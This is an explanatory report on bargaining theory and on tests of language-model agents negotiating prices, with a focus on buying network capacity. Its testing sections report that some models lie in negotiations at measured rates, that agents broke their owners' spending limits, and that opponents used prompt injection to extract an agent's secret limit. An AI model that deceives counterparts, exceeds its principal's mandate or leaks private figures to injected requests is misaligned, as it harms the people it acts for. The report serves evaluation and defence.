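The more patient side gets the larger share. When offers follow each other quickly, each side's share is proportional to the other side's rate of loss from delay. If A loses value twice as fast as the operator, the operator gets two thirds of the $70 and the price rises to $106.67. A customer in a hurry, such as the trading firm in the negotiation draft, therefore pays more.

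Software agents may fit this theory less well than people do. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe two cases in which the neat result disappears:

- Each round may have a fixed cost, such as a fee for running a language model, instead of a percentage loss. A tiny difference then decides everything. If the operator moves first and pays one cent a round while A pays two, the operator takes the entire surplus and the price is $130.
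- Prices may come in whole cents while a round of delay costs less than a cent. Almost any division can then be stable, because neither side can make an offer that is better by less than a cent. Binmore and colleagues thought this case unusual. For agents that trade offers ten times a second it is the normal one, since each round of delay costs A about a tenth of a cent.

Their survey also covers what happens when a bargainer can go elsewhere. Suppose a rival operator offers A the same 60 units for $105. A would gain $25 from that offer, less than the $35 it gains at $95, so its threat to leave isn't credible and the price stays at about $95. If the rival charged $85, the operator would have to match it. If a designer instead entered the $25 gain from the $105 offer into Nash's formula as A's gain without a deal, the price would be $82.50. An agent that uses the formula therefore needs a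 clear rule for whether to treat a rival's offer as a fallback it already receives or one it would have to end the negotiation to take.

The outcome also depends on when a bargainer can leave. In the basic version, a bargainer can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to make a better one. If a bargainer can instead make an offer and leave as soon as the other side refuses it, several outcomes are possible, and in some of them a "take it or leave it" offer works. Binmore and colleagues connect this version with markets where traders make binding deals quickly by telephone, and negotiation by software is at least as fast.

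### When each side hides its limit

Nash assumed that each bargainer knows the other's preferences exactly. Real agents don't, and they have good reason to mislead each other. A neutral program could collect both limits and set the price at the midpoint, but each side could shift the price by lying. If A claims that its limit is $100 instead of $130, the price falls from $95 to $80. If A is honest and the operator claims that its costs are $90 instead of $60, the price rises to $110. If A claims $85 and the operator claims $90, the program finds no zone of agreement, and they lose a deal worth $70 between them.

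A better program cannot remove this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller who each know their own limit and have only probabilities for the other's. The two limits are independent, every value within each side's range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be certain that a worthwhile deal exists. They proved that, without outside money, no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

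- The two sides trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and never otherwise.
- Each side does best by reporting honestly if it expects the other to be honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its limit.

The theorem covers every procedure, including counter-offers and sealed bids, even if agents bluff. Its honesty condition doesn't exclude bluffing because a program could collect honest limits and then do the bluffing for both agents. Bargainers can reach any outcome of bluffing by reporting honestly to such a program instead.

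Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple procedure in which both sides submit a sealed price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose A's value for the 60 units and the operator's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $50 to $150. In equilibrium, A bids two thirds of its value plus $25, and the operator asks two thirds of its cost plus $41.67.

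With a value of $130 and a cost of $60, A bids $111.67, the operator asks for $81.67, and they trade at $96.67. If A's value were $80, it would bid $78.33, which is below the operator's ask of $81.67, and they would miss a trade with a combined gain of $20. The two formulas produce a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25, a quarter of the range.

If the range has length 1, the probability density of a gap g between value and cost is 1 − g, so the expected gain from all worthwhile deals is the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Counting only gaps of at least 1/4 gives 9/64. The procedure therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%, and loses about 16%. It completes only 9/16 of the worthwhile deals, but the ones that fail are those with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better for these ranges.

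A loss of 16% may be tolerable, and it arises only if the parties are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the capacity costs between $50 and $70 and is worth at least $100 to A, both sides always gain from a fixed price of $85. The loss can therefore be avoided if the operator publishes its costs or the customer's need is obvious.

When agents take turns making offers instead of submitting sealed prices, some deals that would have failed are reached slowly instead. Rubinstein's immediate agreement depends on each side knowing what the other will accept. In the 1984 paper *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, where the parties lack some of this knowledge, they reveal their limits gradually, and faster when they lose more from delay. An agent that wants to look like a customer with a low limit has to behave like one, including being willing to wait.

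Network deals also cover more than one good, and a customer may value bandwidth and low latency together more than the sum of their separate values. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) models two parties negotiating over just two assets, and even then each party has three private numbers instead of one.

More competition brings traders' bids closer to their true limits. In *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) found that, with m traders on each side of a market, the gap between a trader's bid and its true limit is at most proportional to 1/m.

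A call for bids is the easiest way for a customer to create competition, provided more than one operator can reach its sites. Smith's contract net uses the same procedure among agents that have no conflict of interest. Suppose A calls for bids on 60 units, and the first operator's cost is $60 and a rival's is $75. If A pays the winner its own bid, the first operator will try to bid just under the rival. It might bid $88 because it expects the rival to bid $90, then lose when the rival bids $80. A would then buy from the operator with the higher cost. If A instead pays the winner the amount of the next-lowest bid, each operator can safely bid its cost, and the first operator wins and receives $75.

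### Payments that make honesty pay

The same idea works when one operator sells to several buyers. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, credit William Vickrey with discovering in 1961 a pricing rule under which each bidder does best by reporting its true values, whatever the others do. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended it into the more general Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. VCG is the standard example of a truthful mechanism, a set of allocation and payment rules under which no party gains by misreporting its values.

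Each firm reports a value for each block. The operator finds the division with the highest reported surplus, which is 60 units for A and 40 for B. Each firm then pays the cost of its own units plus any surplus its presence takes away from the other firm.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the firm's own units | $60 | $40 |
| The other firm's gain, at cost, if this firm were absent | $50 | $70 |
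| The other firm's gain, at cost, with this firm present | $40 | $70 |
| Harm to the other firm | $10 | $0 |
| Payment | $70 | $40 |

Without A, firm B would take 60 units worth $110 at a cost of $60 and gain $50. With A present, B gets 40 units worth $80 at a cost of $40 and gains $40. A therefore pays $70, which is the $60 cost of its own units plus the $10 that B loses. A gets 60 units with or without B, so B pays only the $40 cost of its own units. After these payments, A gains $60, B gains $40 and the operator makes $10.

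When the operator charged only its costs, B could gain $10 by claiming that 60 units were worth $125 to it. Under VCG, the same claim still wins B the 60 units. This leaves A with 40 units and reduces A's gain at cost from $70 to $50. B therefore pays $60 for its units plus $20 for the harm to A, a total of $80. The units are really worth $110 to B, so it gains $30 instead of the $40 it would gain by reporting their value honestly.

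This works because a firm's report can change which block it gets, but not the price of that block, which depends only on costs and the other firm's report. When each firm pays for the harm it does, the division that is best for the firm also has the highest total surplus, and an honest report leads the operator to choose it.

These payments don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the example treats the operator's costs as known. Suppose A is the only buyer and the operator also needs a reason to report its costs honestly. By the same logic, A should pay $60, the cost it imposes, and the operator should receive $130, the value it provides, so someone else would have to supply the missing $70. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the smallest subsidy needed for every worthwhile trade to happen is 1/6 of the range, which equals the expected gain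 from trade.

Another drawback of VCG is that the operator makes only $10, compared with $80 from a posted price of $1.80 a unit. This may be enough to stop an operator from using it. The operator usually chooses the procedure, so a rule that is good for the system as a whole may not be adopted without a regulator or strong competition.

Buyers can also cheat together. A pays $70 rather than $60 only because B reported a value of $110 for 60 units. If B lowers that report to $90, B still gets 40 units for $40, but A pays only $60. A can share the $10 with B, at the operator's expense. *Bidder collusion* (2006) calls collusion "probably the most serious practical threat to revenue" in auctions and notes that designers of new auctions give it little attention. The operator also has to follow its own rules. If it invented one bid of $75 for 40 units, of the kind that *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024)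 describes on eBay, it would raise A's payment from $70 to $105.

A spending ceiling also causes problems. If A's wallet prevents its agent from bidding more than $100, the agent reports $100 for 60 units and $90 for 40. The operator sees a surplus of only $80 from giving A the larger block and $100 from giving it to B, so B gets the 60 units. A's gain falls from $60 to $50 and the total surplus from $110 to $100, even though A would have paid only $70 for the larger block. The operator could apply the ceiling to the final payment instead of the bid, but if B's bids were higher, A might win at a price above $100 and be unable to pay. A firm using such an auction should set its agent's ceiling at its reservation value and rely on the payment rule to keep the price down.

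### Services built from shared parts

So far the firms have competed for one path. Many services need several resources at once, possibly from different owners. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city that detects traffic accidents. Its cameras feed street-level computers, which feed an AI model in a commercial cloud. Raw video must stay within the city's systems, the cloud company sets its own terms, and alerts must arrive in time to be useful.

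Their paper examines when a market can allocate such chains of services exactly, meaning with the highest possible total value, while keeping bidders honest. This depends on which services share which resources. Each resource has a list of services that need it. The structure is laminar if, for any two lists, either they share no services or one contains the other. If two lists overlap and each has a service that the other lacks, there is a crossing.

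For example, suppose a network link and a server each have room for one more job, and three agents each want to run a job.

| Job | Needs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Video feed | Link | $7 |
| Traffic alert | Link and server | $10 |
| Data analysis | Server | $6 |

The link's list contains the video and the alert, and the server's list contains the alert and the analysis. The lists cross because they overlap at the alert. A fast and natural "greedy" method admits the most valuable job first and then adds whatever still fits. Here it admits the alert, worth $10, which leaves no room for the video and the analysis, worth $13 together.

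In a laminar structure, the greedy method always finds the best answer. For instance, if the analysis also needed the link, every job on the server's list would also be on the link's. The link could then carry only one job, and the alert would be the right choice.

The crossing also removes the agents' incentive to report honestly. Suppose the operator uses the greedy method and calculates VCG-style payments from its results. An honest video agent is left out and gains nothing. If it claims that its job is worth $11, the greedy method admits the video first and then the analysis. The other agents now receive $6 (the analysis) instead of the $10 (the alert) they would have received without the video agent, so the video agent pays $4 for something worth $7 to it. This lie happens to increase the total value, but the operator can no longer trust the reports and cannot tell which lies help.

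Lovén and colleagues tested the theory in 32,020 simulation runs. They compared three networks with the same eight resources: a tree, in which the lists are nested or separate; a "parallel fan", in which the shared resources all have identical lists; and the tree with one extra connection that creates a crossing. On the crossing network, the greedy method fell short of the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds at high load and 1.3% at medium load. On the other two networks, it never fell short at high load.

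Even in the worst of 2,000 high-load rounds, the greedy method achieved 95.3% of the best possible value. The effect on honesty was more serious. A search for profitable lies at twenty combinations of agent numbers and capacity found none on the tree or the fan. On the crossing network, lying was profitable at thirteen of the twenty, exactly those where the greedy method had failed to find the best allocation.

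An honest auction is still possible when there is a crossing, because VCG payments keep agents honest whenever the operator finds the best allocation. The operator can use methods other than the greedy one to look for it, but an exact search can take impractically long on large, tangled networks. Many crossings are easier to handle. In the three-job example, prices of $6 for the link and $5 for the server still produce the best result, because the agents for the video and the analysis buy and the agent for the alert will not pay $11. Lovén and colleagues identify a broad class of crossing networks where such prices always exist and standard optimisation software could find the exact allocation. Their own test network belongs to this class, so the 14.7% reflects the use of a shortcut more than a limit on markets. On the more tangled networks they generated, no clearing prices existed in about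 8% of rounds.

Rules, like cables, can create crossings. When the researchers imposed a shared capacity budget on two services in different domains, the tree, which had been exact, fell short in 14.4% of rounds. A legal requirement to keep two linked jobs in the same region could have a similar effect. Giving each domain its own budget fixed the problem, but the network then admitted about ten fewer jobs a round. The wallets in the negotiation draft raise a related problem on the buyers' side, because the proof that market-clearing prices exist assumes that an agent's purchases don't draw on a shared budget.

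### What an integrator does

As a remedy, Lovén and colleagues propose an integrator, an intermediary that takes control of a group of interdependent resources and sells simple products made from them. Buyers see only the products and how many are available. In the traffic example, one integrator would handle everything from the cameras to the extracted features and keep the raw video inside the city. A second would handle the cloud model. Customers could buy the complete chain as one service, with a capacity equal to that of the lower-capacity half.

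If all the resources in the group serve the same products, this simplification loses nothing. If their lists cross, the integrator has to stop offering something it could sell. In the three-job example, it could drop the alert and sell one video slot and one analysis slot, which removes the crossing and produces the best result, $13. But if the alert were worth $20, the integrator would turn away the most valuable job.

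The simulations show the same trade-off. On the crossing network, an integrator reduced the share of inexact rounds from 14.7% to zero, measured against what it chose to sell, and cut the median delay by 17%. Much of the speedup came from admitting about 18 fewer jobs a round, out of roughly 92. The speedup also assumes that the integrator itself adds no delay, and an overhead of 31 to 41 milliseconds per job would cancel it. On the fan, where the simplification is exact, the integrator admitted about a third more jobs and ran 9% slower.

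An integrator also has to describe its capacity correctly. In one test, an integrator advertised the combined capacity of its internal paths, ignoring a bottleneck that every job had to pass through, and the fan accepted 67 jobs a round when it had room for 50.

These integrators are all parts of the infrastructure, with no interests of their own. A real one would probably be a company seeking profit, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis of brokers suggests how it would behave. In their uniform example, a broker that controls all trade between buyer and seller earns the most by allowing a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least half the range. That captures half of the possible gain, compared with 27/32 when the two sides deal directly. An integrator might still be worth having on a badly tangled network, but its customers would need some protection against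 its market power.

### When posted prices do as well

The simulations also compared markets with posted prices, which don't depend on honest reports. The market in this comparison raised and lowered prices for a fixed 15 steps, then gave priority to the agents that reported the largest gains. It did not use VCG payments.

One alternative to the market was a posted price that the operator reset every round according to demand, much as cloud companies price their spare capacity. At medium load, the market produced more value than this responsive price in all six cases (three networks, each with and without an integrator). At high load, the responsive price did better in four of the six. Its largest lead at that load was about 4% of the best achievable value, and it trailed by at most 1.4%. Fixed posted prices roughly matched the market at high load if the operator had tuned them for that load,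 but did worse if it had tuned them for a different one.

The comparison overstates the market's performance because it assumes that agents report truthfully. In a separate test, agents could gain by lying to this market on both the tree and the crossing network, usually by exaggerating their values by 10% to 30%. On the tree, lying benefited the agent in 4% of runs at full capacity and in 94% when capacity fell to a tenth. A price-adjusting market is therefore easiest to manipulate when capacity is scarce, which is when an operator most needs it to work.

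For a single operator selling ordinary bandwidth, a posted price that responds to demand is probably the sensible starting point. It is fast, reveals little about the customer, and doesn't require anyone to trust anyone else's reports. An auction with VCG payments makes more sense when demand is hard to predict, the buyers are unlikely to collude, and the structure is simple enough to solve exactly. Lovén and colleagues simulated stylised networks, so the size of these differences on a real network is unknown. When they used recorded runs of language-model agents instead of invented jobs, the greedy method fell short in 2.6% of rounds on a workload with a crossing and in none on a laminar one.

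Even where the auction is exact, it makes honest reporting the best strategy only within a single period, and network agents could renegotiate every few minutes. In the two-firm auction, A truthfully reports that 60 units are worth $130 to it, pays $70 and gains $60. The operator now knows A's limit and could set a minimum price of $129 for the same block in the next period, which would reduce A's gain to $1. If A's agent expects this, it has a reason to understate its value in the first auction, because the VCG payments for that auction don't compensate it for losses in later ones.

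## Testing how well a language-model agent bargains

Even under good rules, an agent that reveals its limit or concedes too quickly will do badly in any procedure that involves haggling, and its principal may never notice. A company can check for this by first running its agent through simulated negotiations. The tester sets both sides' limits and tells each agent only its own, then works out afterwards whether a deal was possible and how good any deal they reached was. A couldn't work this out in a live negotiation, because it knows what 60 units are worth to it but not what they cost the operator.

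### What to measure

In this table's examples, A is again the only customer, with a limit of $130 an hour for 60 units that cost the operator $60.

| Measure | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | Do the agents agree when a deal is possible and walk away when it isn't? | They should agree if the units cost $60, but not if they cost $140 |
| Share of the surplus | How much of the gain does the agent win? | At a price of $110, A wins $20 of the $70, or 29% |
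| Total surplus | Do the agents find the most valuable deal? | A deal for 40 units produces only $50 |
| Breaches | Does the agent exceed its budget or accept a loss? | A pays $135 for 60 units |
| Leaks | Can the other side learn the agent's limit from its messages? | A's agent writes that it can't go above $130 |
| Robustness | What changes against a stronger or hostile opponent? | A's share falls from a half to an eighth |

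A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. An agent that accepts any price up to $130 has a perfect deal rate and no breaches, but it may gain almost nothing. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters acted as a seller before and after special training. Its share of the surplus rose from 18.6% to 77.0%, but its deal rate fell from 73.7% to 70.7%, so a tester who counted only deals would have concluded that the training made it slightly worse.

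The tester also needs to know what counts as an offer. If an agent writes "$95 might work", it could be making an offer or just thinking aloud. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives agents one function for binding offers, another for accepting or rejecting them, and a third for ordinary messages. A program can then calculate every result from the log. The typed calls in the negotiation draft would let a company score its agents in the same way.

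### Hard bargaining and friendly bargaining

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) reported on a Yale study of five leading models, which it did not name. The description matches the April paper by Bergemann and colleagues, which tested models from 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. A deal was possible for only 400 of the products. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then negotiated in turns for up to ten rounds.

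These are the average results for the products on which a deal was possible:

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

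OpenAI's o3 won the most from each deal and also closed the most deals, although a hard bargainer might be expected to lose more of them. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. As a buyer, it conceded the most slowly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals. The study compared only five models, and o3 differs from the others in many ways, so we can't tell whether its high opening price caused its better results.

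Across pairings, the buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, to 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3. If those shares applied to A's 60 units, A would pay $86.74 an hour in the first case and $121.88 in the second.

Sellers won most of the surplus in nearly every pairing, and Bergemann and colleagues attribute this partly to sellers posting the first price. Even when o3 bargained against a copy of itself, the seller won 67.7% of the surplus. The operator also quotes the first price in the negotiation draft, so a customer should test its agent against an opponent that starts with a high price.

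*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition, run from MIT, in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, although they earned less than cold agents when a deal was reached. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made but reached fewer of them.

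This fits the Yale results better than it first appears to. Warm agents in the competition asked questions and expressed thanks, which they could do without conceding on price. o3 opened aggressively but then moved towards its opponent's position. A failed negotiation is expensive for a firm like A that has no other supplier, so a friendly agent that concedes slowly is probably worth trying first.

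Accounts of the competition differ on its size because the paper has several versions. An early version gave about 120,000 negotiations. The July 2025 version gives 180,098 negotiations among 451 agents designed by 278 people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants for the 2026 publication.

### Finding the best deal, not just a price

A network contract covers quantity, delay and availability as well as price, so two agents can agree quickly on a deal that is worse for both than another they never considered. When a buyer and seller haggle only over price, as they might for a chair, they are dividing a fixed gain.

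*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models bargain, using exercises from a business-school negotiation course. In one exercise, the two sides negotiate a job offer with several terms, and each side cares more about some terms than others. On a normalised measure of the total surplus, 23 pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874. When two copies of the same model negotiated, GPT-5 averaged 0.960, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.754.

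Zhu and colleagues then added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 0.903 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.860, while GPT-5 hardly changed. With this help, none of the models did significantly worse than the students. A company with a mid-range model may therefore gain more from better software around the model than from a new model.

The results overstate how well language models bargain in general, because Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models and kept 13. They dropped models that failed to walk away when no deal was possible or couldn't complete the job-offer exercise. Surplus scores also don't measure honesty. The researchers measured a lie rate of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2.

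Liang and Xu studied a negotiation closer to a purchase of network capacity. A buyer and a seller must agree on both a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows its own demand. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 of these negotiations. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the best possible surplus, before counting losses from delay.

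The agents were slow, though, taking 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal bargainers of economic theory. Liang and Xu calculate that the delay used up 21% to 34% of the best possible surplus. That figure depends on how much value a deal loses in each round, and they present it as a stress test. It would overstate the loss for agents that trade offers in fractions of a second, but it may be more realistic if every counter-offer has to wait for a new capacity forecast or a person's approval.

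Stronger models took 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, while weaker models took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%. A tester who rewards quick agreement could therefore select the worse agent.

### Breaking the limit

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an early failure from a 2025 study of automated consumer bargaining. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

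Newer models agree to losing deals less often, but the rate varies widely with the test. Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. But in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, frontier models acting as sellers sold below cost in up to 38.3% of episodes, while the specially trained Qwen model never did. A good record in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how even a strong model will perform in another.

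An agent's results also depend on its opponent. In the Yale tournament, every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations where both sides' limits allowed a deal. The instructions helped by making each agent calculate its gain before acting. When the limits allowed no deal, o3 as a buyer still talked GPT-4.1 into selling at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. It never succeeded against a copy of itself. A company that tests its agent only against copies of that agent could therefore miss this weakness.

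The fixed spending check in the negotiation draft would have blocked the $900 iPhone, but it would not block a purchase that is within budget and still makes a loss. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. A's check would compare each offer with the value of the quantity offered, and it would run on A's own systems so that the operator doesn't see the figures.

A test can also miss an error rate high enough to matter in use. The trained Qwen model made no sale below cost in 256 episodes, but a model with a true error rate of 1.2% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. An agent that renegotiates every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so that error rate would mean more than three bad deals a day. To be reasonably confident of no more than one a day, a tester would need about 860 runs without an error, and the runs would have to resemble the real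 negotiations.

### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents by having them trade real belongings on behalf of their owners. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee received a $100 budget and an agent, and the agents then traded in a chat channel without consulting anyone.

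Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic compared sales of the same item in different markets and estimates that an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, a broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

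The participants did not notice the difference between the deals Opus and Haiku got them. They rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

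A network customer would have the same problem. If A's agent buys 60 units for $110, A sees a price well below its $130 limit and cannot tell that a better agent would have paid $90. A could check by replaying a sample of past requests in simulation with a different model on its side. The replay needs a realistic imitation of the operator's agent, which A would have to build from its own records.

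The 2025 consumer study found a smaller gap, with buyers who used weaker agents paying about 2% more. General ability alone does not explain the size of the gap in either study, and Liang and Xu show that it can be a misleading guide. When both sides ran the same model, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model was highly capable, yet as a seller against other companies' models it kept only 27% of the surplus. An operator that chose it as a seller from a general leaderboard would have chosen badly, though the operator's customers might have benefited.

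Researchers disagree on whether better instructions can make up for a weaker model. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain hard did not buy for significantly less, or sell for significantly more once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees' agents traded books, similarly found that the choice of model affected the results of negotiation more than the instructions did. But in Liang and Xu's experiments, an instruction telling the agents how quickly a deal lost value for each side explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental design produced.

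The instruction "negotiate hard" specifies a style, while Liang and Xu gave a number that both agents knew. Their result fits Rubinstein's theory. The effect is probably smaller outside the experiment, because a real operator would not see the instructions to A's agent, and the agent would have to show its patience by waiting.

Project Swap also tested whether agents knew what their owners wanted, a step that usually comes before bargaining. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and less because of how they traded. An enterprise agent has traffic measurements, which should help, but a test should still check whether it asked for the right quantity and grade of service before scoring the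 price.

### When the other side learns the limit

An agent can leak its limit by accident or because its opponent tricks it. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI Meets Negotiation* warns that some bots will reveal their final offers early if an opponent knows how to ask. Vaccaro and colleagues found competitors using prompt injection, which hides instructions to the other agent inside an ordinary message. A tester can imitate both tactics by including some opponents that ask for the limit outright and others that hide the request in the text of a quote.

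How much a leak harms an agent depends on how the opponent uses the information. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They ran the same negotiations several times, changing only what the agents knew. In the main comparisons, both sides used the same model.

In the simplest game, a buyer and a seller bargain over one price. The score is four times the product of their gains, divided by the square of the total surplus. An even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. For A's 60 units, a price of $95 would score 1 and $110 would score 0.82.

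Erdogan and colleagues first told the agents only that a deal was possible, then told them both sides' exact limits. With up to six messages, the exact figures raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. If every negotiation had ended in a deal, a score of 0.17 would mean one side took about 96% of the surplus. The same score could also come from five failures in six negotiations, so a tester should report the deal rate with the score.

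Knowing the other side's limit can also prevent deals. In a sealed-bid market with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4% when the agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. When they knew the exact figures, they achieved only 64.1% and 62.1%. The sellers asked for more, and the buyers offered too little to meet them. For instance, an operator that knows A's limit is $130 might ask for $120, while A, knowing that the operator's cost is $60, bids $70. They would then miss a deal with a combined gain of $70.

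A third game comes closer to a contract for both bandwidth and low latency. Two agents exchange quantities of two resources that they value differently. In one version, each agent knows only which resource the other prefers, and in another it knows the other's exact values. Knowing the exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 find better exchanges, raising its total gains from 72.1% of the maximum to 85.6%, but GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8%.

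A customer with a strong agent has reason to tell the operator that low latency matters more than bandwidth, but not how much either is worth to the customer. The operator can then propose a sensible combination of the two without learning how far it can raise the price.

### A bad deal that passes every check

MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a prototype in which nothing appears to go wrong. A retailer's agent has to buy 100 tents for at most $94 each and must keep that limit secret from the suppliers' agents. One of the four suppliers fails the identity check, and another won't go below $95. The other two will go down to $86 and $89, though the buyer doesn't know this.

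In early runs, before the buyer had a competitive supplier to use as leverage, it paid an average of $91.88, and in 3 of 20 runs it paid the full $94. The signatures were valid, the supplier had proved its identity, the price was within the mandate and the audit record was complete. Yet the cheapest supplier would have accepted $86, so at the average price the retailer may have overpaid by as much as $588 on the order. No single run looked suspicious, and the developers noticed the pattern only when they compared the prices from all 20.

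The prototype guards against direct leaks with an automatic test that searches outgoing messages for private figures. The test compares numerical values instead of text because the developers found that a model had written one private figure as "9.168k" and, another time, in full-width digits.

Later runs had the opposite problem. Once the suppliers' agents also used a language model, five identical runs all ended at exactly the supplier's lowest price. The suppliers had no reason ever to walk away, so the buyer risked nothing by pressing them, and its perfect score was weak evidence of bargaining skill. MACH Alliance fixed this by giving each supplier private circumstances, such as another interested customer or an approaching end of quarter. A simulated network operator needs something similar, such as other demand for the same path.

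The prototype also had a problem with timing. The buyer negotiates with several suppliers at once, and without a rule to stop it, it would order from whichever reached an acceptable price first. The developers made it wait for every supplier's final answer, which in the standard run let it choose an offer of $91.68 over one of $92.24.

Repeating the same negotiation with the replies in a different order is an easy way to test whether their order affects which seller wins. Simulated markets of customer and business agents, such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, could extend the test to many sellers. For network capacity, a rule that the agent wait for other operators' quotes before choosing also needs a deadline, because a good quote may expire in the meantime.

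### From consumer goods to network capacity

The failures in these experiments are more likely to carry over to network purchases than the exact percentages are. An agent that concedes too fast when buying a lamp will probably do the same when buying bandwidth, but the size of its loss depends on the products, the opponents and the limits the tester chose. In the Yale tournament, for example, agents could look up past prices for each item. A network path at a busy hour may have no public price, which makes it harder for a buyer to recognise an inflated opening quote.

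Leverage also differs, because a shopper can usually find another seller, while a company may have only one operator that reaches both of its sites. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that people adjusted to the situation, while the models tended to take positions at the extremes of the zone of agreement whatever their bargaining power. An agent that does the same could alienate its only supplier or fail to take advantage of a rival's offer, so a tester should run the same request with and without an alternative operator.

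The biggest difference from buying a used bicycle is that operators negotiate repeatedly, so an operator can use what it learns about A in the next deal. An agent that wins a good price today by revealing that it is in no hurry may get a worse price next week as a result, and a test that scores each negotiation separately will miss this.

Small gaps also add up. If a weaker agent pays 2% more for a service that costs $90 an hour and runs all year, it spends about $16,000 extra. But frequent purchases give A far more evidence than the participants in Project Deal had. A can randomly assign similar requests to two agents and compare what they pay.

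A useful trial for a network agent would therefore run for at least a simulated week against an operator's agent that remembers earlier deals and adjusts its quotes. The tester would score A's gain over the whole period, including any service failures, and check how accurately the operator could estimate A's limit by the end. The trial would also need other customers, since capacity that A wins is no longer available to B.

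## Experiments in which agents divide network capacity

A few research teams have had language-model agents divide network capacity, either in simulation or on small 5G testbeds. In each experiment, a single team wrote all the agents, so the results apply to agents with different owners only if each agent had its own goals and could have gained by misleading the others.

### Planning for the average or for the worst cases

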